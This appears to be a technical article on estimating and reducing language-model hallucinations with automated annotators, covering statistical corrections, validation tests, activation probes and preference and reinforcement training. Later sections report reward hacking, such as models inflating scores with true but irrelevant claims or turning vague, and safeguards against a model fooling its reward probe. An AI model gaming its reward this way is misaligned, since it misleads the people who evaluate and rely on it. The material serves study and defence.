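Suppose an automated annotator flags 19% of 10,000 entities as hallucinated. People label another 200 chosen at random and find 12 hallucinations (6%), while the annotator flags 42 of the same 200 (21%). The PPI estimate of the hallucination rate is 19% + (6% − 21%) = 4%. This is lower than the human figure of 6% because the annotator flagged a larger share of the small sample than of the large set, which suggests that the sample happened to contain more hallucinations than usual.

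The trouble is that a poor annotator's flags also vary for reasons unrelated to hallucinations. Here the annotator's two-point difference may be mostly false alarms, and subtracting all of it adds noise. *PPI++* (2023) therefore tunes how much weight the automated labels get:

θ_λ = λ θ_PPI + (1 − λ) *h̄*

where *h̄* is the rate in the human sample. Setting λ to 0 ignores the annotator, and setting it to 1 gives the original version. The value that minimises the variance is

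λ = Cov(*h*, *a*) / [(1 + *n*/*N*) Var(*a*)]

For an annotator with the entity pipeline's error rates and a true rate of 5%, λ is about 0.2. The estimate in the example becomes 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 6% = 5.6%.

With unlimited automated labels, tuned PPI reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between human and automated labels. The reduction is 13% when the true hallucination rate is 5% and 39% when it is 30%. The next table gives the number of human labels needed for a 95% margin of error of two percentage points.

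| Method | True rate 5% | True rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 460 | 2,020 |
| Rate correction with a new random calibration set | 3,070 | 3,200 |
| PPI, untuned | 1,350 | 1,590 |
| PPI, tuned | 400 | 1,240 |

At 5%, the untuned version needs nearly three times as many human labels as human labelling alone. Tuning prevents this, and *PPI++* reports that the tuned version is "essentially never worse" than either human labels alone or untuned PPI. Real studies will need more labels than the table shows, because errors cluster within answers, so 460 entities from 20 answers carry less information than 460 from separate answers.

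A two-point margin is also rather wide for a good model. To estimate the difference between hallucination rates of 5% and 4% to within one point, people would have to label about 3,300 entities from each model. Tuned PPI would cut that to roughly 2,900.

PPI's core assumptions include a representative human sample and an annotator that is independent of the data used for the estimate (*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, 2026). Developers who adjust an annotator's prompt until it matches 200 human labels therefore can't use the same 200 labels to correct it, because they would underestimate its errors.

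An unrepresentative sample can badly distort the estimated hallucination rate. Suppose a researcher studying errors assembles a sample in which half the entities are hallucinated, while the true rate in the full set is 5%. People would label 50% of the sample as hallucinated and the annotator 48%, so untuned PPI would add two points to the annotator's 19% for the full set and give 21%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 5%, because it uses the annotator's recall and false positive rate instead of its average error. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

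Fiedler found PPI++ steadier in simulations, where each model had its own human-labelled sample. The choice of method depends mainly on which human labels are available. Tuned PPI is safer when people have labelled a fresh random sample of each model's outputs. If the only labels come from an old or deliberately balanced set, the Rogan–Gladen correction may be the only option, but it relies on error rates that nobody has checked on the new model.

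### Why the saving is limited

Dorner and colleagues prove that a good automated judge can't always save many human labels, however many answers it checks. When the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts on a model's output and a small random sample of that output has true labels, no unbiased method has a lower variance than tuned PPI. If the judge agrees with the truth on at least half of the items but no more often than the model is right, the squared correlation between its verdicts and the true labels is at most 0.5, so it can save at most half of the human labels.

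For example, suppose a model gets 5 of every 100 entities wrong and an automated annotator misjudges 5 of the 100. At best, the annotator catches all 5 errors and raises 5 false alarms. Half of its 10 flags are then wrong, and tuned PPI saves 47% of the human labels. If some of the annotator's 5 mistakes are missed errors rather than false alarms, tuned PPI saves less.

The theorem applies to the entity pipeline when 5% of entities are hallucinated, because the pipeline is then less accurate (about 84%) than the model (95%). When 30% are hallucinated, the model's accuracy is only 70%, so the theorem no longer limits the savings to half of the human labels, but the pipeline still saves only 39%.

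An automated annotator can agree with the truth on most items without reducing the number of human labels needed. If 5% of items are hallucinated and the annotator flags a random 5%, it agrees with the truth on 90.5% of items and reports the right hallucination rate on average. But its labels are uncorrelated with the truth, so confirming the reported rate would require enough human labels to measure the rate directly.

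Dorner and colleagues tested the limit with models from 2023 and 2024 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers. With yes-or-no verdicts, the possible saving in human labels exceeded half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The saving rose somewhat when the judge gave a probability instead. Llama 3.1 405B could then save more than half the labels when judging Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate, but not when judging models close to its own level.

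The theorem assumes that judging an item is about as hard as getting it right, but this is doubtful for hallucinations. A model usually writes a biography from memory, while an annotator can search the web for each name in it. Dorner and colleagues accept that larger savings in human labels are possible when judging is easier than the task, or when there is plenty of data to train a specialised judge. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit on these savings rises from one half to three quarters.

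That exception is hard to maintain as models improve. An annotator with 95% recall and a 2% false positive rate would save 66% of human labels when 5% of entities are hallucinated. When only 1% are hallucinated, the same annotator makes more mistakes than the model it checks and would save 30%. The annotator keeps the same advantage only if its false positive rate falls along with the model's hallucination rate.

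Developers can also try to get around the theorem's limit by dividing the answers into groups, such as biographies and legal questions, and applying PPI to each group separately. Dorner and colleagues found that this rarely improved on ordinary grouped sampling by more than a factor of two for the strongest models. The theorem also covers only unbiased methods. A developer could save more labels by accepting some bias, but would need human labels to measure that bias.

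### Why detectors need examples of errors

The second limit concerns the kind of labels a detector learns from. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask whether a detector could learn to recognise hallucinations from true statements alone.

In the formal setup, each possible world is the set of statements that are true in it. The detector is given the list of possible worlds but not which one is real. It receives the real world's true statements one at a time, in any order, and can check whether the language model would produce any given statement. After receiving each true statement, it outputs an answer to whether the model ever produces a falsehood. It succeeds if its answers eventually become right and stay right, in every possible world and for every order of statements.

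Karbasi and colleagues prove that automated hallucination detection is possible exactly when the detector could work out which of a collection of possible worlds is the real one. Computer scientists have studied that problem since the 1960s, and in 1980 Dana Angluin characterised the few collections for which it can be solved.

A town has numbered bus routes, and either every whole number is a route or only the numbers from 1 up to some limit are. A language model lists every whole number as a route, and a detector has to judge whether the model is right from real routes revealed one by one. After routes 1 to 40, the detector can't tell whether there are more. If it labels the model right, the town may have exactly 40 routes, and if it labels the model wrong, route 41 may come next. Whatever rule the detector follows, some sequence of routes will make it either settle on the wrong answer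 or keep switching answers forever.

(The paper's own example uses the multiples of each whole number, and the paper wrongly says that detection is impossible there. A detector can take the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has seen, which eventually identifies the right set. The mistake doesn't affect the theorem.)

The problem is solved if the detector also sees false statements marked as false, because it can then check whether the model produces any of them. In the bus example, being told "there is no route 41" settles the question. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this works for every countable collection of worlds, because any false statement the model makes will eventually appear with its label.

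The result is of limited use because the detector is only guaranteed to succeed eventually. It may need an enormous number of labelled errors, and Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many, as well as what happens if some labels are wrong. Their standard is also very strict, since a single falsehood among infinitely many statements counts as hallucination. They suggest studying a milder version, in which the detector only has to decide whether falsehoods exceed some share of the output.

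They argue that their simplifications make the negative result stronger, because the detector fails even with unlimited time and computing power and training data that contains no mistakes. But unlike most automated annotators, the detector can't look up a claim it chooses. An annotator with a timetable, for example, can check route 41 directly. The theorem therefore applies better to detectors that learn from a fixed collection of text than to annotators that search for evidence.

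Karbasi and colleagues prove that labelled errors can make detection possible where true statements alone can't. They conclude that human feedback is critical, but their proof doesn't depend on who labels the errors. Planted errors come with labels, and a search-based annotator can label others. These sources reduce the need for people to label training data, but only if the planted errors resemble natural ones and the annotator's labels are mostly right. Checking either condition takes some human labels.

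### Deciding when a model may replace people

Sometimes the aim is to replace human annotators rather than to correct a rate. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test for this decision. It needs at least three people, who label the same 50 to 100 items. The researcher then follows these steps:

1. Leave out one person, and measure on each item how well that person's label and the model's label match the labels of the remaining people.
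2. Calculate the share of items on which the model matches at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person matches at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the model's share is higher than the person's share minus a margin ε, which allows for the model's lower cost.
4. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests.

The model passes if it wins against at least half of the human annotators. Calderon and colleagues suggest setting the margin ε to 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The margin is widest for experts because they cost the most.

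Unlike a comparison with the majority vote, this test defines how well a model must do to be good enough. The model only has to do about as well as individual people, who also sometimes disagree with the majority. Calderon and colleagues tried six models from 2024 on ten datasets, few of which involved hallucinations. On nine of the ten, at least one model passed with some form of prompt.

In SummEval, one of the datasets, experts gave the top consistency score of 5 in 89% of cases. Mistral 7B passed the test for consistency, although its scores across the dataset hardly correlated with the experts' (0.12). Like the experts, it gave mostly 5s, while the other models gave 5s only about 30% of the time.

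The same thing can happen whenever hallucinations are rare. Suppose 5% of items are hallucinated, and three people each catch 90% of those and wrongly flag 2% of the rest. Compared with any one of these people, an annotator that flags nothing agrees less with the other two on 3.6% of items and more on 1.9%. The gap is less than two points, so with 100 items the annotator would normally pass even with the strictest suggested margin. An annotator with the entity pipeline's error rates would report that 19% of items are hallucinated instead of 5%. Its gap is 13 points, but it would probably pass too with the margin for experts and about 200 items.

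Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives more weight to items with rare labels. Studies that apply the test to hallucinations should use that version and also report recall and the false positive rate.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor that doesn't require the same people to label every item. For each item, the test draws three human labels at random and replaces one with the model's. It then uses Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa, to compare agreement within these mixed groups with agreement among people alone. By default, the model may increase disagreement by at most 10%. Repeating the procedure on many random resamples of the items shows whether the result could be due to chance.

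Because alpha corrects for chance agreement, this test is much harder to pass by flagging nothing. In the example with three people, alpha is 0.61 for people alone, and the model can lower it by at most about 0.04 and still pass. The annotator that flags nothing would lower it to 0.29 and the one with the entity pipeline's error rates would lower it to 0.30, so both would fail.

Omar and colleagues applied the test to 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%) with a standard prompt that asked for reasoning, and in 95 (47%) with the best prompt for each. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. On several other datasets, no model passed.

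One image dataset also had reference labels, which allowed a check on the test. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 less accurate ones.

A model can still pass by making the same mistakes as people, since both tests use only human labels as the standard. Omar and colleagues also advise against using their test when human agreement is below 0.2, because in their simulations a model that answered at random began to pass once agreement fell below 0.1.

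About 100 items were often enough in both simulations and real data. At three labels per item, that is 300 human labels, compared with the 400 that tuned PPI needs to estimate a 5% hallucination rate to within two points. Results differed so much between datasets that passing on news summaries would be weak evidence that the same model can be trusted with medical records, so people would have to label a new sample of those records.

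## Using automated labels to select, train and monitor models

Even when an annotator has passed a validation test, its wrong labels can do more harm if developers use them to choose answers or train models than if they only publish a hallucination rate. One wrong label changes the rate only slightly, but selecting the answers the annotator rates highest also selects false ones that it fails to flag.

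### Choosing among several answers

The simplest use leaves the model as it is. The model answers a question several times, an automated annotator labels every attempt, and the user sees the cleanest one. Gu and colleagues tried this with ANAH-v2, their self-trained annotator, on questions from HaluEval. Two models from 2023 and early 2024 each wrote 36 candidate answers per question, and the method picked the candidate *n* with the lowest hallucination rate:

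*n*\* = argminₙ (*C*ₙ + *U*ₙ) / *L*ₙ

Here *L*ₙ is the number of sentences in the candidate, and *C*ₙ and *U*ₙ are the numbers labelled contradictory and unverifiable.

Gu and colleagues used measures that don't depend on ANAH-v2 to check whether the chosen answers were better. An entailment score, based on a separate model's judgment of whether one text follows from another, rose from 25.00% to 37.01% for InternLM2-7B and from 31.25% to 36.03% for Llama 2 7B. Word overlap, measured by ROUGE-L, rose by only two or three points. The gain looks real, but the chosen answers still mostly failed the entailment test.

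The annotator also needs a reference document, and a developer who has one could simply give it to the model before it answers. On the ANAH-v2 questions, InternLM2-7B hallucinated in 88% of its sentences without the document and in 19% with it, by the annotator's own labels.

The formula counts sentences with no checkable fact as free of hallucination, so adding such sentences lowers an answer's hallucination rate without correcting any errors. If one of an answer's two sentences is false, its rate is 50%. Adding two pleasantries would lower the rate to 25%, and a polite refusal would have a rate of 0%.

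Selection also works badly on questions the model usually gets wrong, which is where users most need it. Suppose an annotator catches 90% of false answers and wrongly flags 10% of true ones, with independent errors. If the model is right half the time, an unflagged answer is right 90% of the time. If the model is right only 2% of the time, an unflagged answer is right about 16% of the time. In that second case, 36 attempts have a 99% chance of producing at least one unflagged answer, so the user will nearly always receive an answer, and it will probably be wrong.

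An annotator used to select answers can't also measure how much the selection improved them. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used ANAH-v2 to choose the best of up to 256 answers from Llama 3.1 8B. The share of sentences that ANAH-v2 passed rose from 48% with one answer to 81% with 256. Some of that rise probably reflects a real drop in hallucinations, but the share would have risen even if ANAH-v2 had been judging style, because the answers were selected by the same judgments used to calculate it.

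### Ranking models

Gu and colleagues also used ANAH-v2 to rank 13 open-weight models, all now old. The annotator produced similar rankings at all three stages of its training, which they took as a sign of reliability. The next table gives the hallucination rates of four of the models when they answered without a reference document.

| Model | Stage 1 annotator | Stage 2 annotator | Stage 3 annotator |
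|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 67B | 33.7% | 33.4% | 47.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 55.7% | 56.9% | 76.1% |
| Baichuan2 7B | 63.2% | 63.5% | 74.0% |
| InternLM2-7B | 74.8% | 75.8% | 87.8% |

The best three and the worst three models are the same at every stage, in the same order. The order in the middle changes, with Mixtral dropping from fourth place to seventh and Baichuan2 7B overtaking it. Measured hallucination rates jump by 10 to 20 points between the second and third stages, so a developer's estimate of how often a model hallucinates would depend heavily on the annotator.

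Agreement between the stages is weak evidence, since each annotator learned from its predecessor's labels. In the published tables, the Stage 2 and Stage 3 rates without documents are also identical to two decimal places for all 13 models on English questions about things, as opposed to people, places and events. Two annotators that labelled the answers separately would be very unlikely to produce this match, so either somebody copied a column or the labels weren't new.

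*Mask-DPO* contains a better argument for trusting the rankings. It scores nine newer open-weight models on ANAH questions with both ANAH-v2 and the *FActScore* method. The two methods have little in common, yet their rankings have a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean the same order. The scores themselves differ widely. Llama 3.1 8B gets 49% of its sentences right by ANAH-v2 and 19% of its facts right by *FActScore*.

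### Flagging errors as the model writes

Checking every answer with a search-based annotator is too slow for a live conversation. A probe, which reads the model's internal activations, can learn from the annotator's labels in advance and then run while the model writes. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* used entity labels from Claude 4 Sonnet to train probes this way.

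At each token *i*, the model computes a long list of numbers, **h**ᵢ. The probe takes this list from a layer near the end of the network, multiplies each number by a learned weight, and converts the total into a probability that the token belongs to a hallucinated entity:

*p*ᵢ = σ(**w** · **h**ᵢ + *b*)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. An entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens.

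Training needs some care because an entity span can be longer than the error it contains. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last digits are wrong. The probe's loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, therefore has two parts:

loss = (1 − ω) Σᵢ *w*ᵢ BCE(*y*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ) + ω Σₛ BCE(*y*ₛ, max *p*ᵢ in *s*)

BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is −log *p* when the label *y* is 1 and −log(1 − *p*) when it is 0, so the loss is largest for confident mistakes. The first sum covers every token, with a weight *w*ᵢ of 10 inside entities and 1 elsewhere. The second sum covers every span *s* and uses only the highest-scoring token in each.

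Suppose the probe gives the four tokens of a hallucinated "born in 2002" probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Before weighting, this span contributes 6.3 to the first sum, mostly because the probe failed to flag "born" and "in". It contributes only 0.1 to the second, because one of its tokens scored high. Training starts with ω at 0, so that the probe gets feedback on every token, and moves it to 1, so that the probe can concentrate on the tokens that reveal the error.

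A stronger version also trains low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of extra weights inside the model. The main comparison is with semantic entropy, which samples ten continuations at the point where an entity begins, groups them by meaning, and measures how widely they spread. If all ten mean the same thing, the entropy is zero. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B on long answers, from 2025:

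| Method | AUC | Recall at a 10% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% |

Asking the model directly whether one of its own sentences contained a hallucination worked poorly on long answers, with an AUC between 0.58 and 0.68 for the two Llama models.

Even the best of these would annoy users of a model that rarely hallucinates. If 5% of entities were hallucinated, only 28% of the entities flagged by the probe with adapters would be actual hallucinations.

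Developers don't have to pay for new labels for every model. The study trained probes with adapters on five models and tested each probe on the other models' answers. AUC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the probe's own model. A probe for Mistral Small 24B did about as well when trained on Llama 3.1 8B's answers as on Mistral's own. Short answers are much cheaper to label, but probes trained only on trivia questions had an AUC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers, however many training examples were used.

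Adapters can change what the model writes. Without restraint, they lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on the MMLU exam from 70.9% to 63.4%, and a judge preferred the adapted model's answers to the original's only 36% of the time. A penalty for departing from the original model's word choices removed the damage and barely weakened hallucination detection.

The study also used the probe to make Llama 3.3 70B stop and decline to answer SimpleQA questions whenever a token's score passed 0.5. This cut the share of questions it attempted from 76% to 19% and raised its accuracy on those from 28% to 50%. Out of 100 questions, it gave about 10 wrong answers instead of 55, but also only about 10 right ones instead of 21. That might be a good trade for a legal database, but most chatbot users would probably dislike it.

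### What a probe inherits from wrong labels

If the annotator's mistakes are random, a probe can still learn the underlying pattern, much as ANAH-v2's later annotators did. Systematic mistakes are harder to deal with because the probe can learn them too. For example, the entity pipeline counts "Insufficient Information" as hallucinated, so a probe trained on its labels may learn to flag entities for being obscure.

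When Claude fails to pick out an error, the error's tokens enter training as background text labelled "not hallucinated". This teaches the probe to ignore such errors, although the low weight given to background tokens limits the harm.

The long-answer tests also score probes against these labels, so a probe loses points when it is right and Claude is wrong. If Claude's false positive rate on real answers matched the 15.8% from the planted-error test, its false alarms were random, and 30% of the entities were really hallucinated, a perfect detector would reach an AUC of only about 0.87. The probe with adapters scored 0.90, so under those assumptions it must have learned to reproduce some of Claude's false alarms. If half the entities were hallucinated, a perfect detector would reach 0.93, and a score of 0.90 would no longer imply that the probe had learned Claude's errors. The published AUC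 isn't enough to determine which case holds.

Tests with known answers avoid this problem. On MATH, a set of competition problems not used in training, the linear probe for the 70B model had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.79 for semantic entropy, an older method. For the 8B model, both methods had an AUC of about 0.85. So the probes pick up something about correctness that didn't come from Claude's habits.

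### Training on preferred answers

Developers can also use labels to change the model. In preference training, they mark some of its answers as good and others as bad, then adjust it to make the good ones more likely.

Huang and Chen (2024), in *FACTALIGN*, were early to do this with automated labels at the level of sentences. GPT-3.5 split each answer into claims and checked them against Wikipedia. A sentence counted as good only if every claim in it had support. A whole answer counted as good if its F1 score passed 0.75, with recall defined as the number of supported claims divided by 100. Huang and Chen chose F1 because precision alone, the share of claims with support, "could be easily exploited" by a model that states one safe fact and stops. (In this part of the literature, precision refers to the model's claims and not to the annotator's flags.)

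Their target had the opposite weakness. F1 for Gemma 2B, a small Google model, rose from 61.7 to 86.5, mostly because its answers made more claims. The number of claims per answer doubled from 67 to 135, while precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%, so the average answer went from roughly 15 unsupported claims to 28. That isn't a reduction in hallucination, though someone who wants a thorough answer might accept it.

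*Mask-DPO* builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to the same question. Let *D*(*y*) be the logarithm of how much more likely the model has become to write answer *y* since training began. DPO minimises

loss = −log σ(β [*D*(preferred) − *D*(rejected)])

where β is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains on the rejected one. The trouble is that the preferred answer is usually just the one with fewer errors. If the Khayyam answer from ANAH won its pair, DPO would make the invented decimal system more likely along with the correct sentence on algebra.

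Mask-DPO uses ANAH-v2 to label every sentence, and the model then learns only from the correct sentences in the preferred answer and the hallucinated ones in the rejected answer. Gu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way on about 8,000 questions and tested it with two annotators.

| Test | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANAH questions, labelled by ANAH-v2 | Score | 49.2% | 77.5% |
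| | Correct sentences, all answers | 461 | 548 |
| | Hallucinated sentences, all answers | 476 | 161 |
| ANAH questions, labelled by *FActScore* | Score | 19.4% | 25.6% |
| | Correct facts per answer | 5.95 | 5.90 |
| | Incorrect facts per answer | 21.3 | 18.6 |
| Biographies, labelled by *FActScore* | Score | 30.3% | 39.4% |
| | Correct facts per answer | 16.8 | 12.2 |
| | Incorrect facts per answer | 31.6 | 15.2 |

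Hallucinated sentences fell by two-thirds as measured by ANAH-v2, the annotator that supplied the training labels. Incorrect facts fell by 13% on the same questions with the other annotator. Gu and colleagues conclude that the model had not seriously exploited ANAH-v2, since both scores improved. The improvement in both scores supports their conclusion to a degree, but a gap this wide is also consistent with partial exploitation.

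Another possible explanation is that *FActScore*'s false alarms hide much of a real improvement. It rejects about four-fifths of the original model's facts on these questions, and many of those rejections are probably wrong. One comparison supports Gu and colleagues. A version of ordinary DPO trained on ANAH-v2's labels beat an earlier method trained on *FActScore*'s labels, even when *FActScore* was the judge. If models were mainly learning to score well with the annotator that labelled their training data, the earlier method should have scored higher on that test.

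The drawback is clearer in the biographies, where the trained model made half as many mistakes but also gave 28% fewer correct facts. The earlier method scored almost as well as Mask-DPO (38.0% against 39.4%) and gave 15.9 correct facts per biography. Mask-DPO is better by percentage alone, but many readers might prefer the earlier method.

### What a model learns from its reward

Mask-DPO collects its answers before training begins. In online reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training and gets a reward for each one, so it has many chances to produce answers that the annotator overrates. Training then reinforces those answers because they scored well. Researchers call this reward hacking, though the model need not intend to cheat.

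Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, developed a reward for long answers by observing how answers went wrong. Their annotator, VeriScore, extracts claims and checks them with Google searches. They cut its time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel. In an early experiment, they asked the model who Leon Wildes was. Its answer described him as an immigration attorney about whom few details were available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Such an answer could contain only true claims and still be useless to someone who wanted to know about Wildes, the lawyer who fought John Lennon's deportation.

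The reward they settled on is

*R* = *F* / (*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ*B*

*T* is the number of claims in the answer, and *F* is the number of those claims that are supported. The first term is a slightly altered form of precision. The second term rewards detail, with diminishing returns. *B* is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. It is meant to catch irrelevant answers. Training compares several answers to the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

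Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B using different parts of the reward. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
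| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The third row is the most worrying. It has the highest precision in the table and far more supported claims than the original model, so it is close to ideal by the annotator's measures, but GPT-4o rated it lowest. When Chen and colleagues read the answers, they found that true but irrelevant general statements had inflated both numbers. Only the GPT-4o ratings in the last column had given a reason to check.

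Surprisingly, rewarding precision alone did not make the answers shorter, although researchers often warn that it will. The extra 1 in the denominator may explain this. A single correct claim earns only 1/2, while 50 correct claims earn 50/51, so the reward favours longer answers. Selecting for precision did have the expected effect earlier in the same project. Before reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues trained the model to imitate whichever of ten answers had the highest precision, and supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer.

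The relevance term repaired most of the damage, but the reward for more supported claims can outweigh it. When λ is 0.1, going from 20 supported claims to 40 adds about 0.07 to the reward, as much as a seven-point gain in precision. At that setting, the model gave many more facts, and GPT-4o again preferred the original.

Chen and colleagues tried to guard against overfitting by using different models for the final evaluation. Training used a Llama model as the relevance judge and the fast version of VeriScore, while testing used GPT-4o and the original VeriScore. But both versions of VeriScore extract claims in the same way and rely on Google, so a model that drifted towards facts that search results easily confirm would score well on both. No person checked the results. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that human checking costs $4 per answer, and they list its absence among their limitations.

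### Rewards for what an answer should contain

Other projects have had the same problem. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models learned to avoid hallucinations by putting less information in their answers, and calls this a critical failure. The easiest way for a model to do this is to be vague. Almost any annotator will pass "Khayyam wrote several works on mathematics", but a sentence that names a work and gives its date could be wrong about either.

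The usual remedy is to add a term to the reward that vague answers can't satisfy. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares a factual checklist for each question before training. It also adds a score from a model of human preferences to keep answers readable, and a penalty for excessive length to discourage padding.

*From Refuse to Richness* (2026) identifies the underlying fault, which is that the standard methods "score what the model chooses to say" rather than what a good answer would include. Its reward uses a rubric for each question that lists the information the answer should cover, based on a reference document where there is one. Under this reward, the immigration-law answer would presumably score very low, because few of its facts would be in the rubric for Leon Wildes. The rubric then becomes the weak point, because a model gets no credit for a relevant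 fact that the rubric omits and would be rewarded for repeating an error in it.

A reward can also cover the reasoning before the answer. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) adds the average factuality of the reasoning steps to a reward for a correct final answer. A model could also raise this average by adding trivially true steps to offset a false one, but it would still need a correct final answer to earn the other part of the reward.

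### Using a probe as the reward

Checking every claim with a web search makes reinforcement learning slow and expensive. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) replaced the searches with probes in *Features as Rewards*, a paper from the company Goodfire, which studies how models work internally. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, first labelled entities in answers by Google's Gemma 3 12B. One probe learned to find the entities and another to estimate whether each was hallucinated.

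When the second probe fires, a separate prompt instructs the model to maintain, retract or correct what it wrote. Two further probes, also trained on Gemini's labels, assess whether a retraction or correction has dealt with the error. Their score is the reward, and scoring with these probes costs about a ninetieth as much as using Gemini.

Prasad and colleagues anticipated two kinds of exploitation. A model in training might change its own activations until the probe classifies them as truthful, so the reward probes run on the activations of a frozen copy of the original model. The trained model can influence them only through the text it writes. It might also write an empty or garbled correction that the probe scores highly, so they multiply the probe's score by separate scores for legibility and for staying on topic, and such a correction gets almost no reward. Chen and colleagues add the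 parts of their reward instead, so a high score on one part can make up for a low score on another.

The full system hallucinated 58% less than the original model. Of this reduction, 10 percentage points came from the model itself becoming more accurate, 35 from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made later errors less likely, and 13 from fixing the flagged errors. A developer who deploys the trained model without its probes therefore loses most of the benefit. Adding the probes and inserted corrections to the original model, without reinforcement learning, reduced hallucinations by about 31%.

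The probes also reproduce Gemini's labelling errors. In monitoring, a wrong label produces a false warning that a user can ignore, but as part of a reward it can teach the model to retract a true statement.

### Correct claims in OpenAI's GPT-5 results

A hallucination rate is easier to interpret next to a count of correct claims. OpenAI published both for GPT-5 in 2025, using a grader that agreed with people on 75% of claims. The models had web access and answered typical ChatGPT prompts.

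| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

In OpenAI's comparison, gpt-5-thinking gave 6% fewer correct claims than o3, and gpt-5-main gave 13% fewer than GPT-4o. If the percentages pool all claims, incorrect claims per answer fell from about 1.1 with o3 to 0.3 with gpt-5-thinking, and from about 1.0 with GPT-4o to 0.6 with gpt-5-main.

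These numbers could come from a model that knew more, or from a copy of o3 that had learned nothing new but left out an average of 0.5 correct and 0.8 incorrect claims per answer. For many questions, leaving those claims out would be worthwhile, since the reader would lose little and avoid most of the errors. Whether it was worthwhile here depends on which correct claims were left out, and the counts can't show that because the fact the user asked for and a passing remark each count as one claim.
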